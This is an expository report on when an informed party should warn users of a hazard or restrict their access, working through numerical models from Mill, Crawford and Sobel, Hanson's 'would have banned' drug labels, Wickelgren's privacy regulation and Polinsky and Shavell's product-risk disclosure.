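# Disclosing a Hazard or Restricting Access When One Party Knows More About the Risk

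## The choice between warning users and limiting what they can do

A party that learns of a danger before the people exposed to it can protect them by warning them and letting them decide what to do, or by limiting what they can do. Drug regulators, manufacturers, doctors, security researchers, biologists and developers of artificial intelligence all face this choice, and they can also do both or neither. Economists study it as a problem of asymmetric information, in which one side of a transaction knows something the other does not. Philosophers discuss much the same problem as one of paternalism, which means overriding a person's choice for that person's own good.

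In this report, the *informed party* is the person or body that knows more about a risk than the people exposed to it and can inform or restrict them. A *user* is anyone who knows less about the risk and decides whether and how to use the risky thing. *Disclosure* means telling some or all users what the informed party knows. *Restriction* means limiting what users can do or obtain, through a ban, a delay, an eligibility rule or a technical limit.

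Governments adopted warnings fairly late. Robinson, Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2019) recount in *Efficient Warnings, Not "Wolf or Puppy" Warnings* that a 1927 US law required the word "poison" on a dozen of the most toxic chemicals. In 1966 cigarettes became the first product to carry a warning about harm that was not immediate, and warnings spread widely only in the 1980s. The question of when a warning is enough is older. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill imagined a man about to step on to an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, Mill wrote, an officer may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. But if the harm is only possible, and the man is an adult in his right mind, he ought to be "only warned of the danger". The economist Max Grossmann (2024), in *Knowledge and Freedom*, reads the passage to mean that an intervener should bring about the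 choice the person would have made with full information.

### One hazard and many users

In a simple model of the trade-off, each user gains a benefit b from an activity, and b varies from user to user. If the activity is dangerous, the user bears a harm h, and each use may also cause an external harm e to other people. The informed party knows whether the activity is dangerous, while users rely on their own estimate p of the probability that it is. A self-interested user therefore goes ahead when b is greater than p times h.

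Suppose that users' benefits are spread evenly from 0 to 100, the harm is 80, and users think the probability of danger is 0.25, but the activity is in fact dangerous. This example excludes external harm for now.

If the informed party stays silent, users expect a harm of 0.25 × 80 = 20, and the 80% whose benefit exceeds 20 go ahead. Their benefit averages 60 but each suffers a harm of 80, so they lose 20 each on average, or 16 per user when those who abstain are included. A ban yields 0 because nobody goes ahead. If the informed party discloses the danger and users believe it, only the 20% with benefits above 80 go ahead. Their net gain averages 10 each, or 2 per user across all users.

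Most of the improvement over silence comes from the 60% of users with benefits between 20 and 80, who lose an average of 30 each when they do not know the truth. A ban and a warning that users believe protect this group equally well. The two policies differ only in their effect on the top fifth of users, who have good reason to accept the danger but cannot do so under a ban.

This ranking does not depend on the numbers. A user who knows the truth goes ahead only when b exceeds h, and so either gains or gets nothing, while a ban leaves every user with nothing. Disclosure that users believe is therefore at least as good as a ban for each user, however benefits are spread. In *The "Would Have Banned" Label*, the economist Robin Hanson concludes that where use of a product does little harm to third parties, rational consumers should be no worse off with a clear label than with a ban, and often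 better off. Robinson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from regulatory practice. People differ in how much they value a product and in how much risk it poses to them, and a ban loses the benefit of letting each person decide whether to use it.

The benchmark holds only if users believe the warning and can act on it. The harm must also stay with the user, and the information must be something nobody can use to cause harm. There must be only one informed party, with no one else able to contradict it or supply what it withholds. Each of these conditions fails in some real cases.

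### An informed party that cares only in part

The calculation so far considered only the users' interests, but an informed party usually has interests of its own. The standard way to combine the two, which *Trade among moral agents with information asymmetries* (2025) also follows, is to assume that the party maximises its own gain plus α times the welfare of others, where α is between 0 and 1. Under *partial altruism*, α is positive but smaller than 1, the weight the party puts on its own gain.

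If the party earns r each time someone uses the product, silence brings it 0.8r − 16α, disclosure 0.2r + 2α, and a ban nothing. It prefers disclosure to silence only when 18α is greater than 0.6r, or α is greater than r/30. The users whom the warning would stop would otherwise lose 30 on average, so the party prefers disclosure when α times that loss exceeds the revenue from one such user. A seller who earns 6 per use discloses if α is above 0.2, while one who earns more than 30 stays silent at any α up to 1.

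Such a seller never prefers a ban to disclosure, because the users who remain after a warning are better off and also pay. If nobody would believe its warning, however, it may have to choose between silence and a ban, and it then withdraws the product only when α exceeds r/20. A seller with α between r/30 and r/20 would warn users if they would believe it, and would otherwise keep selling without a warning.

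The analysis so far assumes that the party earns money from use. Some informed parties are instead worse off with each use, for instance because they are blamed when something goes wrong. If each use lowers the party's payoff by c, disclosure brings it −0.2c + 2α, and it prefers a ban whenever α is below c/10. The same party also has a reason to withhold good news, which would increase use. If the activity had been safe, telling users so would have raised their average welfare from 48 to 50 and the share going ahead from 80% to 100%, and the party would have volunteered this only if α exceeded c/10.

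Grossmann analyses a case similar to this last one. In his model, a "Choice Architect" governs a "Chooser" who picks between two options. She gives weight φ to her own preference and 1 − φ to his. If he never makes mistakes, she imposes her preference only when φ is at least one half. If he can make mistakes because he lacks information, an architect with a φ below one half values his freedom less, but she can restore its value by informing him. An architect with a higher φ benefits from mistakes that lead him to choose what she prefers, and she may prefer to leave them uncorrected. Grossmann calls this "paternalism by omission" and uses it to explain why health officials do not correct people who overestimate the risks of smoking.

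He also ran two experiments in which some participants, the architects, decided whether another person, the chooser, could choose freely between a sure sum and a lottery. The architects knew the lottery's odds, the choosers sometimes did not, and the architects had no money of their own at stake. When choosers had full knowledge, intervention fell by more than 60%. In the second experiment, architects could control the choosers' information as well as the choice. Most passed the information on, and only about 3.3% appeared to withhold it to justify stepping in. This is fairly encouraging about people with r equal to zero, but it is weak evidence about firms or agencies with something to lose. Architects in this experiment also leaned towards caution. They imposed the sure sum in 79.6% of cases where both parties preferred it, but imposed the lottery in only 52.2% of cases where both preferred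 that.

### Whether users believe the warning

A warning that some users disbelieve can easily do worse than a ban. If a share q of users believe the warning and act on it, while the rest keep their estimate of 0.25, the average outcome is 2q − 16(1 − q). This is above zero only when q exceeds 8/9. The threshold is so high because each unconvinced user loses 16 on average, while each convinced user gains only 2.

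The same arithmetic applies to *heterogeneous information*, meaning differences in what people know or believe about the same risk. If half the users already know about the danger and the informed party says nothing, the average is −7. A ban protects the half who don't know, but each person in the other half loses 2. An eligibility rule that admitted only those who understood the danger would do better, with an average of +1. Driving licences work roughly this way, as do rules that reserve unregistered securities for sophisticated investors. Robinson and colleagues caution that such categories work only if users and enforcers can easily recognise who belongs to them, and that within any easily defined category some people would still want the product and others would not.

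The average outcome depends on the spread of users' beliefs as well as their mean. If every user's estimate moves to the same p, the average outcome is 2 − 32(1 − p)², which reaches zero at p = 0.75. If two thirds of users become certain of the danger while one third stay at 0.25, the mean estimate is again 0.75, but the average outcome is −4. Because the loss grows with the square of the error, a warning that everyone partly believes can produce a better average outcome than one that convinces most people and leaves the rest unmoved.

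Why would users doubt an informed party that has told the truth? Often because they cannot tell that it has. *Cheap talk* is communication that costs nothing and that the listener cannot check. The founding analysis is by Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, who studied a better-informed sender and a receiver whose action affects both. They showed that in equilibrium the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports, in effect, only the interval in which the truth lies. Under further assumptions, the receiver does better as the two parties' preferences grow more similar. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem stands.)

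Alexander Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a course at MIT, works through a version in which detail is quickly lost. The severity of a hazard is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the receiver chooses a level of precaution to match it. The sender has a bias of 0.1, meaning that the sender wants precaution to be that much higher than the receiver does. Exact reports are not credible, because the sender would exaggerate every number and the receiver would discount it. The sender can still credibly choose between two messages, "below 0.3" and "above 0.3". The receiver answers the first with precaution of 0.15 and the second with 0.65. A sender who sees a severity of exactly 0.3 would like precaution of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so no sender gains by switching messages. No finer report is possible at this bias, and once the bias reaches 0.25 the sender can convey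 nothing. There is also always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender therefore has no reason to make messages informative.

In the numerical example, a seller who could persuade everyone that the dangerous product was safe would earn r − 30α, compared with 0.2r + 2α for telling the truth, so it gains by lying when α is below r/40. Users who know this have no reason to believe such a seller, and its reassurances have the same effect on them as silence. In Hanson's model of drug bans, *Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk*, users have cause to doubt regulators too, because even a small market failure gives regulators a reason to lie about quality.

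Disclosure works differently when the informed party can prove what it says. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a continuum from speakers who can lie freely to speakers who can withhold information but cannot lie. When speakers cannot lie, economists expect *unraveling*, in which silence is read as bad news until every party with verifiable information discloses it. Sanford Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained it with a seller of boxed apples who may say as little as he likes but nothing false. A buyer who reads "at least six apples" concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. A buyer who reads nothing concludes that the box is empty. *Silence is Safest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), crediting the economist Paul Milgrom, starts the argument with the firm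 that has the best news. That firm discloses it, which makes the firm with the next-best news look worse if it stays quiet, so that firm discloses too, and so on.

In the example, a seller with a safe product would prove it was safe and gain the fifth of users who had stayed away. Users would then take silence to mean danger, and only those with benefits above 80 would go ahead. The outcome is the same +2 as under full disclosure, even if the seller's α is zero.

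This result depends on demanding conditions. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) lists the known obstacles: the audience may be unsure whether the party has any evidence, disclosure may be costly, and naive listeners may fail to draw the inference. The first obstacle seems especially serious for hazards. Everyone knows that a grocer can count apples, but users often don't know whether a company has tested for a particular danger, so its silence may mean only that it never tested.

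### Users who cannot act on what they know

A user may believe a warning and still be unable to act on it. Robinson and colleagues sort the people who receive a warning by whether they should stop using the product and whether they do. The value of the warning is the gain to those who rightly stop, minus the loss to those who stop even though the product was worth the risk for them, minus any distress to those who continue. In the example, the first term is 0.6 × 30 = 18, which raises the outcome from −16 to +2. If the warning also scares the top fifth of users into stopping, they lose 10 each, or 2 per user overall, and the outcome falls to 0. In this sense, a ban is equivalent to a warning that makes everyone stop, including those for whom the product is worth the risk.

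If half of the people who should stop cannot, for example because they are addicted or have no alternative, the warning is worth only 9 and the average outcome is −7. Mill allowed for such cases by making exceptions for children and for people who are delirious or too agitated to reflect. Robinson and colleagues put more weight on ordinary difficulty with numbers. They think only an exceptional few could use quantitative risk information to work out their own level of risk and weigh it against their benefits, and they accept that more prescriptive rules may be warranted where people cannot process what they are told.

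Vague warnings are also a problem because a label that goes on every product above some threshold of risk doesn't show whether the product is just over the threshold or many times past it. An economist writing at Econlib (2013) argued that Californians had learned to ignore the cancer warnings required by the state's Proposition 65 as "white noise" because the labels don't convey degrees of danger. That is one observer's impression, not a measurement. In the model, a label that raised everyone's estimate from 0.25 to only 0.5 would leave users at −6, which is better than no warning but worse than a ban.

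### Harm to other people

Suppose each use also causes an external harm of 15. Users who know their own risk still go ahead when b exceeds 80, because the extra 15 falls on someone else. Disclosure then yields 2 − 0.2 × 15 = −1, so the ban is better. Better information does not help here because the users are not mistaken about their own interests.

A ban is still a crude remedy because it also stops users whose benefit exceeds the total harm to everyone. If the authority instead discloses the danger and charges 15 per use, only those users, whose benefits are above 95, go ahead. The net gain to society is 0.125, counting the revenue as a transfer.

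| Policy | Share who go ahead | Outcome per user, no external harm | Outcome per user, external harm of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 80% | −16 | −28 |
| Ban | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| Believed disclosure | 20% | +2 | −1 |
| Believed disclosure and a charge of 15 | 5% | +0.875 | +0.125 |

The gain over a ban is tiny, and collecting the charge could easily cost as much as the gain is worth. The charge also requires knowing the size of the external harm and observing each use.

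External harm also changes which option a partially altruistic party prefers. If it earns revenue of r per use and no charge is available, it prefers silence when α is below r/45, disclosure when α is between r/45 and r/5, and a ban when α is above r/5. A seller who earns 4 per use would therefore withdraw the product voluntarily only if α were above 0.8.

One person's best choice can also depend on what others choose, as when drivers leaving a flooded town all want the emptiest road. For a class of problems that allows for this, *LQG Information Design* (2023) finds that telling everyone everything maximises total welfare only in the special case where there is no such dependence. Otherwise, telling different people different things is better.

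In each of these cases users cause harm through the activity itself, but information can also be the means of harm. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an *information hazard* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The kinds he lists include data hazards, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen; idea hazards, in which the general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the details; and attention hazards. An adversary faces a vast number of possible ways to do damage, and publicly discussing the most worrying ones narrows the search, even if every fact discussed was already in print.

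*Warning information* lets people avoid a harm, while *enabling information* is information or capability that helps someone cause one. "This lock can be opened without a key" is mostly a warning. Instructions for opening it are mostly enabling, though the owner may need them to test a repair. The two are often hard to separate. In Bostrom's example, the better a society identifies its greatest vulnerabilities in order to defend them, the more useful its conclusions become to an attacker. The problem is acute for developers who consider publishing an AI model's weights, the trained parameters that let anyone run it, because the same file is useful to both defenders and attackers.

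Suppose that disclosure in the model helps someone do harm averaging k per user. Disclosure then yields 2 − k, which is worse than a ban once k exceeds 2 but better than silence until k reaches 18. A party that can ban the activity and a party that can only speak may therefore reasonably reach opposite decisions from the same facts. A charge on use does not reduce k, because the person who does the harm may not be a user. Often the informed party can do better by telling users that the danger exists while withholding the details that would help an attacker.

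Restricting access can also reveal information. Bostrom observes that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since an adversary who notices them may infer that the idea is valuable. His paper catalogues possible harms but expressly leaves open how common they are and how they compare with the benefits of openness. It therefore gives reasons to look for a k but does not help estimate one.

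### More than one informed party

A second informed party can make warnings more credible. Wolitzky describes a case with two senders in which the receiver has a response that both senders dislike, whatever the facts. If the receiver chooses that response whenever their reports conflict, honest reporting by both is an equilibrium. A patient who refuses a drug whenever its maker and the regulator contradict each other comes close to this strategy. Refusal hurts the maker, and also the regulator if it wants patients treated. Wolitzky notes that assuming such a response exists is not necessarily realistic. The strategy also doesn't help the patient if the maker and the regulator share a bias and can coordinate their reports.

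Restriction usually works less well when more parties are involved. Suppose one supplier withdraws the dangerous product without explanation, and a fifth of users, drawn evenly from the whole range, switch to another supplier's substitute, still believing the danger is unlikely. The average outcome is −3.2. If the first supplier also explains why it withdrew the product, and users believe it, the outcome is +0.4, which is still less than the +2 from a plain warning with no ban. Disclosing warning information is therefore more valuable when users can get around a restriction. The same is not true of enabling information, because a single holder who publishes it undoes the restraint of all the others, and none of them can take it back.

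## Why drug regulators ban products they could label

In many countries a company cannot sell a medicine until a regulator approves it. If the regulator refuses, nobody can buy the medicine, however well they understand the danger. The regulator could instead let the company sell the medicine with the label "would have banned". In the simple model, a warning that users believe is at least as good as a ban for every one of them, so the model does not easily explain why regulators refuse.

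Hanson proposed a law, perhaps a constitutional amendment, that would stop regulators from banning products whose use does little harm to third parties. Regulators would instead attach a standard symbol, such as a skull and crossbones, and a short public campaign would explain it. Users who did not trust the regulator could ignore the symbol.

Hanson's doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics* (1998), reviews the usual explanations for bans and finds all of them incomplete. Harm to other people explains some bans, but drug regulators do not seem to distinguish contagious illnesses from others. Industry influence is surely present, but a government that wanted to enrich an industry could do it more cheaply with cash. If labels take too much effort to read, special shops could sell unapproved products to people who had passed something like a driving test. If people misjudge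 risks as consumers, they presumably misjudge them as voters too, so it is unclear why they elect politicians who promise bans.

Hanson's own explanation for the bans, in *Warning Labels as Cheap-Talk* (2003), is that users have reason to doubt the label. The thesis gives an earlier version of the model with the full algebra.

### A regulator with slightly different aims

Suppose every drug has a place Q on a scale from 0 to 100, according to how much of it fully informed users would take. At 0 they would take none. The regulator knows Q, while users know only that every value is equally likely. For a drug at Q, users would like to take Q, but the regulator would like them to take Q + β. If they actually take x, the payoffs are:

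- users: −(x − Q)²
- regulator: −(x − Q − β)²

The regulator learns Q, then either bans the drug, which sets x to 0, or announces how much people should take. Users then work out the average quality of the drugs that would receive that announcement, and take an amount equal to that average.

A regulator might want less use than informed users would choose (a negative β) because it favours the makers of a rival product. It might want more use (a positive β) because sellers with little competition charge too much, so people use too little. This disagreement can be small. In Hanson's example with 100 firms making each of two competing products, a regulator who cared only about total welfare had a β of at most about one point.

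Now suppose β is −5 and users believe exact reports. For a drug at 60, the regulator wants users to take 55, so it reports 55. Users who know the regulator's aims read "55" as 60 and take 60. The regulator then has to report 50 to get them to take 55, and users adjust again. The regulator cannot report a number below 0, so more and more drugs share a report of 0 and users cannot tell them apart.

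The regulator can use only broad labels. With β at −5 it can use at most three, covering drugs from 0 to 53, from 53 to 87, and from 87 to 100. Users respond by taking 27, 70 and 93, the average of each range. As in Wolitzky's example, each boundary falls where the regulator is indifferent between two labels. The bottom label, which is the sternest, is also the broadest and gives users the least information, because they know that this regulator would like to pass safer drugs off as more dangerous ones.

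### How the power to ban weakens warnings

For a drug at 5, this regulator wants users to take none, but even its strongest warning label leads them to take 27, so it will ban the drug if it can.

Suppose the regulator gains the power to ban drugs and users have not yet adjusted. It bans every drug below 18. Users then realise that a drug with the bottom label must lie between 18 and 53, and take 36 instead of 27. The label now discourages use less, so the regulator bans everything below 23, and users become even more confident. The boundaries between the labels shift too. In equilibrium, the regulator bans every drug below 31, and the lowest label covers drugs from 31 to 74.

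If users knew the quality of every drug, the same regulator would ban only those with quality below 10. Users' ignorance and distrust therefore triple the number of bans. The effect is proportionally larger when the disagreement is small, because the banned share grows roughly with the square root of the bias.

In the table, users' loss is the average squared gap between what they take and what they would take with full information. With no information, it would be 833. The figures are for the equilibrium with the most labels.

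| Use the regulator wants, compared with informed users | Drugs it bans if users are informed | Drugs it bans if users are uninformed | Users' loss, labels only | Users' loss, bans allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 less | 100% | 100% | 833 | 3,333 |
| 5 less | 10% | 31% | 159 | 179 |
| 0.5 less | 1% | 10% | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 more | 0% | 0.5% | 16.6 | 16.8 |
| 5 more | 0% | 8% | 159 | 187 |

Users do worse in every row when the regulator can ban products, though only slightly worse in the middle rows. They still get most of the benefit of having a regulator, unless the regulator is extreme.

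The power to ban also changes what a warning means. With β at −5, users who see the strongest warning on a drug that is still on sale take 53, more than the 50 they would take if they knew nothing about the drug. They take more because they can infer from the label that the regulator reviewed the drug and allowed it.

In *Robin, Radon, and Regulation*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that because regulators usually care more about safety than the public does, people can infer that a choice regulators leave to them isn't very dangerous. A child whose mother says "I don't approve, but it's your choice" can reason the same way. Regulators who expect people to make this inference have to be stricter than they would like.

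Caplan followed this logic when he built a house and could choose whether to install a vent for radon, a radioactive gas. Since the US Environmental Protection Agency left the choice to him, he concluded that the risk must be very small and declined the vent. He later read that radon is among the most dangerous indoor pollutants, and wondered where Hanson's argument had gone wrong. Caplan may have applied it to the wrong case. Permission is reassuring only when it comes from a body that could have refused it, so if the agency had no power to require vents, he could infer nothing about the risk from its inaction. An agency might also leave the choice open because the risk is serious in some houses and negligible in others.

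### When a regulator would rather not have the power

Hanson's second result is that a regulator who expects people to use too little of a drug would not ban it if users were informed, and would prefer to commit in advance to allowing it when users are uninformed.

When β is +5, the regulator's average squared loss is 184 with labels only and 215 with the power to ban. Users are also worse off when the regulator can ban. They match their use of each drug on sale to the average quality for its label, but they use none of the banned drugs, so average use is lower than informed users would choose. The regulator dislikes this shortfall even more than users do because it already thinks people use too little.

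The regulator still bans drugs once it has the power. For a drug at 2, it would like users to take 7. Its lowest label would lead them to take 26, because they assume it would have banned anything really bad. A ban leads them to take 0, which is closer to 7 than 26 is. Each ban makes sense at the time, but the regulator would have been better off if everyone had known from the start that it could not ban anything. Hanson calls this a commitment failure and suggests a constitutional rule like the one that protects printed media in the United States.

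He proves the result for a broad class of preferences, not only for this example. One condition is that use under a ban must fall between the level users would choose if they were certain the drug was the worst possible and the level they would choose after hearing the worst label from a regulator with no power to ban.

The result does not extend to regulators who want less use. At β of −5, the power to ban reduces the regulator's loss from 184 to 155, so it would keep that power even though users would benefit if it gave it up. But users sometimes gain from such a regulator's bans. After trying about a dozen variations of the model, Hanson found a case in which most drugs are good and the regulator wants roughly 20 points less use. Users trust the regulator so little that they learn nothing from its labels, but they can learn from a ban, because the regulator would not want to ban a good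 drug. When it bans the worst 40% of drugs, users are better off than with a regulator that can only label drugs.

Viscusi and Zeckhauser argue in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (2015) that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives too much weight to errors of commission, such as approving a harmful drug, compared with errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse. Such an agency resembles the regulator with a negative β. It would resist losing the power to ban, so a legislature or the voters would have to take that power away. That looks unlikely, since a 1976 Harris poll cited by Hanson found that 85% of the American public favoured federal regulation of product safety.

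Even a regulator who would benefit from the commitment might not realize it. When Hanson described the idea on a mailing list (*Re: On Banning Drugs, Vitamins, etc.*, 1996), Peter McCluskey asked why regulators would want to avoid bans, since most people find it hard to believe that their own work harms others.

### Bans that reassure buyers

In Hanson's model, users can get information only from the regulator. Abraham Wickelgren, in *The effect of consumer inferences on privacy regulation when information is costly*, lets users investigate for themselves and finds a reason for bans that does not depend on distrust of the regulator.

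In his model a single seller offers a product whose harm is high, medium or low. The government and the seller know the level of harm, while each user knows only what fraction of it they would suffer, from none to all. The government first commits to a policy, such as banning the product whenever its harm is high. The seller then sets a price, and each user decides whether to pay a cost k to learn the level of harm before deciding whether to buy. The least vulnerable users buy without investigating, and the most vulnerable neither investigate nor buy. Only users in between may find it worth paying k.

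Suppose the product is worth 30 to every user and costs nothing to make. For the most vulnerable user, its harm is 90 with probability 0.2, 30 with probability 0.4, and 10 with probability 0.4, for an average of 34. Users' vulnerability is spread evenly, and investigating costs more than 5, so no one does it. The seller charges 15. Users buy if their expected harm is below 15, so 44% buy, and the total gain to users and seller averages 9.9 per user.

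If users know that the government bans the high-harm version, the average harm of anything on sale falls to 20 and 75% of users buy it. The average gain rises to 13.5, even though there is nothing to buy a fifth of the time. Without the ban, the high-harm version would have produced an average gain of 4.5, because most of its buyers would not have been very vulnerable. The ban eliminates that gain, but it also leads more people to buy the safer versions, which more than makes up for the loss.

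When nobody investigates, a ban like this raises total welfare if it reduces the average harm of the products on sale by a larger percentage than it reduces the share of products that are on sale. Here it reduces average harm by 41% and the share on sale by 20%. If the high harm were below 45 instead of 90, the ban would lower total welfare.

The seller's expected profit also rises in this example, from 6.6 to 9. Wickelgren shows that a ban can therefore encourage firms to invest in safer products, although it may also discourage them from developing a product at all.

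Economists usually expect a tax to be at least as good as a ban, since a high enough tax has the same effect on sales. This does not follow in Wickelgren's model, because he assumes that users draw conclusions from bans but not from taxes, which governments impose for many reasons and sellers can hide in the price.

| Policy | Share who buy the high-harm version | Share who buy the safer versions | Average gain per user |
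|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 44% | 44% | 9.9 |
| Best tax on the high-harm version, which users do not notice | 33% | 44% | 10.0 |
| Ban on the high-harm version | 0% | 75% | 13.5 |
| Label or small tax that users understand | 17% | 75% | 14.25 |

The best unnoticed tax, about 7.3, discourages the right number of people from buying the high-harm version but does nothing to reassure buyers of the others. If users understood the tax as well as they understand a ban, the tax would be the better policy. It is also better when the worst harm is modest, because a government can set the tax low or at zero and keep a useful product available. When investigation costs very little, neither policy helps, because users can find out what they need to know. In a version of the paper that also covers harm to health, Wickelgren finds cases where a ban is best at intermediate costs of investigation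 but not at low or high ones.

The last row of the table raises Hanson's puzzle again. If users can understand that the government bans the worst products, why can't they understand a label that identifies the same products? Wickelgren replies that a simple warning does not tell people how much they personally would suffer. But in his model people already know how vulnerable they are, so the label would give them all the information they lack. He accepts that informing fully rational consumers without limiting their options is always better when the government can do it. His argument for bans therefore needs another reason why labels fail, and Hanson's account of distrust could provide one.

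### Users who pay no attention

Hanson's model assumes that users read labels and reason correctly about them. If nobody reads labels but everyone knows that the regulator bans the worst drugs, even an unbiased regulator bans the bottom third, and users' loss falls from 833 to 370. If users do not think about the regulator and take 50 of everything on sale, it bans the bottom quarter and their loss falls to 521. Removing the power to ban would hurt users in both cases, so Hanson's proposal depends heavily on people paying attention.

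Inattention has the opposite effect in Wickelgren's example. Users who do not notice the government's policy still expect an average harm of 34, so they buy no more of the safer versions than before. The ban then removes a product that was useful on average without reassuring anyone, and the average gain falls from 9.9 to 9.0. The results differ because Hanson's inattentive users take large amounts of drugs that are bad for them, whereas the product banned in Wickelgren's example did more good than harm overall. Protecting inattentive people is a good reason to ban products that would harm most of their users, but a poor reason to ban products that harm only a vulnerable minority.

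### Regulators with a reputation to keep

A regulator judges many drugs over the years, and users eventually learn something about the drugs they take. Hanson left open how much this would make the regulator's advice more credible.

Suppose β is −5, the regulator can only label drugs, and users discover each drug's true quality after using it. They believe the regulator's exact reports until they catch it lying, and from then on believe only the three broad labels. Lying about one drug lets the regulator avoid a loss of 25 on that drug, but it then loses 184 instead of 25 on every later drug. So it does better by telling the truth if it gives each drug at least 14% of the weight it gives the one before. Most agencies presumably care about the future more than that, so reputation could solve much of the problem if lies were easy to detect.

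A regulator's exaggerated warnings often go undetected. A side effect may be rare or take years to appear, and users may be unable to tell an exaggeration from an honest mistake. Bans make detection even harder, because people who never take a drug cannot discover that it was better than the regulator claimed. If the drug instead carried a "would have banned" label, some people would still take it, and their experience would provide a check on the regulator.

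In Wickelgren's model, the government needs a reputation for carrying out bans. Suppose the high harm in the example is 60. A ban then raises the average gain from 12.1 to 13.5. But once users trust that the worst products are off the market, 75% of them will buy whatever is on sale. If the government then allowed one high-harm product, the average gain from it would be 5.6, compared with zero under the ban. But if users expect such exceptions, they can no longer trust that the worst products are off the market. When the high harm is above 80, the government has no reason to make an exception, because allowing the product would cause a net loss.

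This makes it risky for a government to relax its rules, even for good reasons. Wickelgren warns that if new officials allow a banned product because they give more weight to the people who value it highly, some consumers may wrongly conclude that it has turned out to be safer.

### Labels that users can check

If the regulator can publish evidence that users can check, exaggeration no longer works, because users treat missing evidence with suspicion. This unraveling argument applies to regulators as it does to sellers. A regulator with β of +5 would then have no reason to ban anything, since its bans result only from users' distrust. One with β of −5 would still ban drugs below 10, because it disagrees even with fully informed users about how much of them to take.

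Published evidence can still be hard to use. A trial report that takes hours to understand leaves k high for most patients. As Wickelgren remarks, even doctors do not present risks as a simple number that a patient could use to decide. Published evidence may help most when doctors or independent experts whom patients trust can read it for them. In Wickelgren's model, making investigation nearly free removes the case for a ban, but a smaller reduction in its cost does not necessarily weaken that case.

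### Evidence on how people read warnings

There is little direct evidence for these models. Wickelgren cites a 2019 study by Bar-Gill, Schkade and Sunstein which found that consumers often draw the wrong conclusions from mandatory disclosures. This supports his doubts about labels but also casts doubt on his assumption that the same people draw the right conclusions from bans. Hanson cites Viscusi and co-authors, who say that people tend to overestimate small risks and underestimate larger ones. If so, a long list of rare side effects could frighten people away from a useful drug, and a warning about a common danger could have too little effect.

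A fall in average use after a warning is not enough to show how valuable the warning was, because that depends on who cut back as well as how many people did.

Regulators ban unfamiliar products more readily than old ones such as alcohol, tobacco and rock climbing, even when the new ones are arguably less harmful. This fits Hanson's account, but it is weak evidence that distrust is the cause, because regulators would do the same if they knew more than the public about new products and tried to protect people from them.

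Hanson's more distinctive prediction is that people disregard labels mainly because they doubt them, and less because they cannot process them. An experiment could test this by giving people the same warning from two advisers, only one of whom can forbid the choice. If Hanson is right, people should take the warning more seriously from the adviser without that power. If they ignore both warnings equally, the problem is more likely to be inattention, and removing the power to ban would not make people listen. Hanson called for laboratory tests of the model in his thesis.

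## Manufacturers who know the risks of what they sell

The regulators that Hanson and Wickelgren describe already know how dangerous a product is. A manufacturer often doesn't know until it pays for tests, so it has to decide whether to learn about the risk before it decides whether to tell anyone. Because it earns money from every sale, a law that forces it to disclose what it knows may discourage it from finding out.

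Polinsky and Shavell (2010) model this problem in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*. Each firm sells a different product with an expected harm h, which the firm can learn by paying a cost k that varies from firm to firm. Buyers know how harms are distributed across products, but they cannot see h or k for a particular firm, or whether it has run any tests. They buy when the product is worth at least its price plus the harm they expect to bear. The firm cares only about profit, so its α is zero. It can prove its findings, for example by having a reputable outside body vouch for its test results. Polinsky and Shavell first assume that nobody can sue the firm.

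### How buyers interpret silence

If the law requires disclosure, buyers infer that a silent firm has not tested its product, and they expect the average harm. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent firm may be ignorant or may be hiding bad news. The harm z that buyers then expect from a silent firm's product satisfies

z = q × (average harm of all products) + (1 − q) × (average harm of products at least as bad as z)

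where q is the probability that a silent firm is ignorant. A firm that knows its harm is below z gains by disclosing it, because buyers will pay more. A firm that knows its harm is above z stays silent.

Unraveling stops because some silent firms don't know the risks of their products, which are no worse than average. A firm with bad news benefits when buyers cannot tell it apart from these firms.

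Suppose harms are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and half of all firms know their product's harm. Then z is about 59, so a firm that knows its product's harm is 90 can say nothing and sell it as if the harm were 59. Even if 99% of firms know their product's harm, z is about 91, and informed firms with harms above that still say nothing.

A firm that doesn't know its product's risks would like to prove this, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that it can't, because a private auditor cannot establish that a firm has no test results. They also assume that the state can find out what a firm knows, since otherwise it could not enforce mandatory disclosure. They acknowledge some tension between these assumptions, but reply that the state can issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath.

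### Using knowledge and acquiring it

Mandatory disclosure makes better use of what firms already know, because buyers hear the bad news as well as the good and don't become too wary of firms that simply don't know the risks.

Firms have more reason to test their products for risks when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. They can hide a bad result, and if they don't test, they lose sales because buyers suspect them of hiding one. More firms therefore test, and some publish good results that buyers would not otherwise have seen.

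Polinsky and Shavell use two examples to show that either rule can be better. With their figures multiplied by ten, a product costs nothing to make and causes harm of either 40 or 60. Of the potential buyers, 90% value it at 50 and the other 10% at 70. Testing costs half the firms 2 per potential buyer and the rest 10, and the firms with the higher cost never find it worthwhile.

Suppose first that 80% of products have the lower harm, so the average harm is 44. Under mandatory disclosure, an ignorant firm charges 6 and sells to everyone. A firm that tests charges 10. It sells to everyone if the harm is 40 but only to the top tenth if the harm is 60, so its expected profit is 8.2. Testing raises expected profit by 2.2, so firms that can test for 2 do so.

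The same firms test under voluntary disclosure, but they hide the bad results. Buyers expect a harm of 46.7 from a silent firm, which charges 3.3 and sells to everyone. If the harm is really 60, nine tenths of the buyers have bought something that harms them by 10 more than it is worth to them. Mandatory disclosure is better here. (If buyers' beliefs stayed the same, a firm with a bad result would disclose it voluntarily only if its α were above about 0.21.)

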